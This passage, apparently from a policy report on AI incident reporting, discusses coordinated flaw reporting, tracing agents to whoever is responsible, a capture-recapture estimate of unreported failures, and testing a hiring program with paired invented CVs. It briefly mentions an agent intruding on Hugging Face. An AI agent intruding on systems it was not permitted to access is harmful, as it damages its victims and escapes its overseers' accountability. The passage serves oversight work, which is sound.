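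A better approach is to collect evidence from people other than the deployer. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a centre that passes their findings to every affected company. GovAI asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, which would help victims like Hugging Face identify an intruder.

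Investigators can estimate how many failures go unreported if they have two separate sources of reports. Suppose deployers report 60 failures in a year, while applicants, researchers and suppliers report 50, and ten failures appear in both sets. Deployers reported ten of the 50 failures that other people found, or 20%. If they reported the same share of all failures, there were about 300 in total (60 ÷ 0.2). The two sets together contain 100, so about 200 went unreported. The real number is probably higher, because conspicuous failures are more likely to appear in both sets. The method works only if investigators can match reports about the same failure, which is another reason to keep the deployer's name or a stable code.

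Such estimates can be reassuring. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the aviation regulator's reporting systems captured 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed.

Hardly anyone outside Ashdene could have noticed its failure, so a second source might have found nothing. Investigators who know which employers use a program can test it themselves. They could send each employer pairs of invented CVs, identical except for the year of the first job, and compare the results. If Ashdene's program kept rejecting the CVs with longer careers and Ashdene had reported nothing, the investigators would have found an unreported fault.
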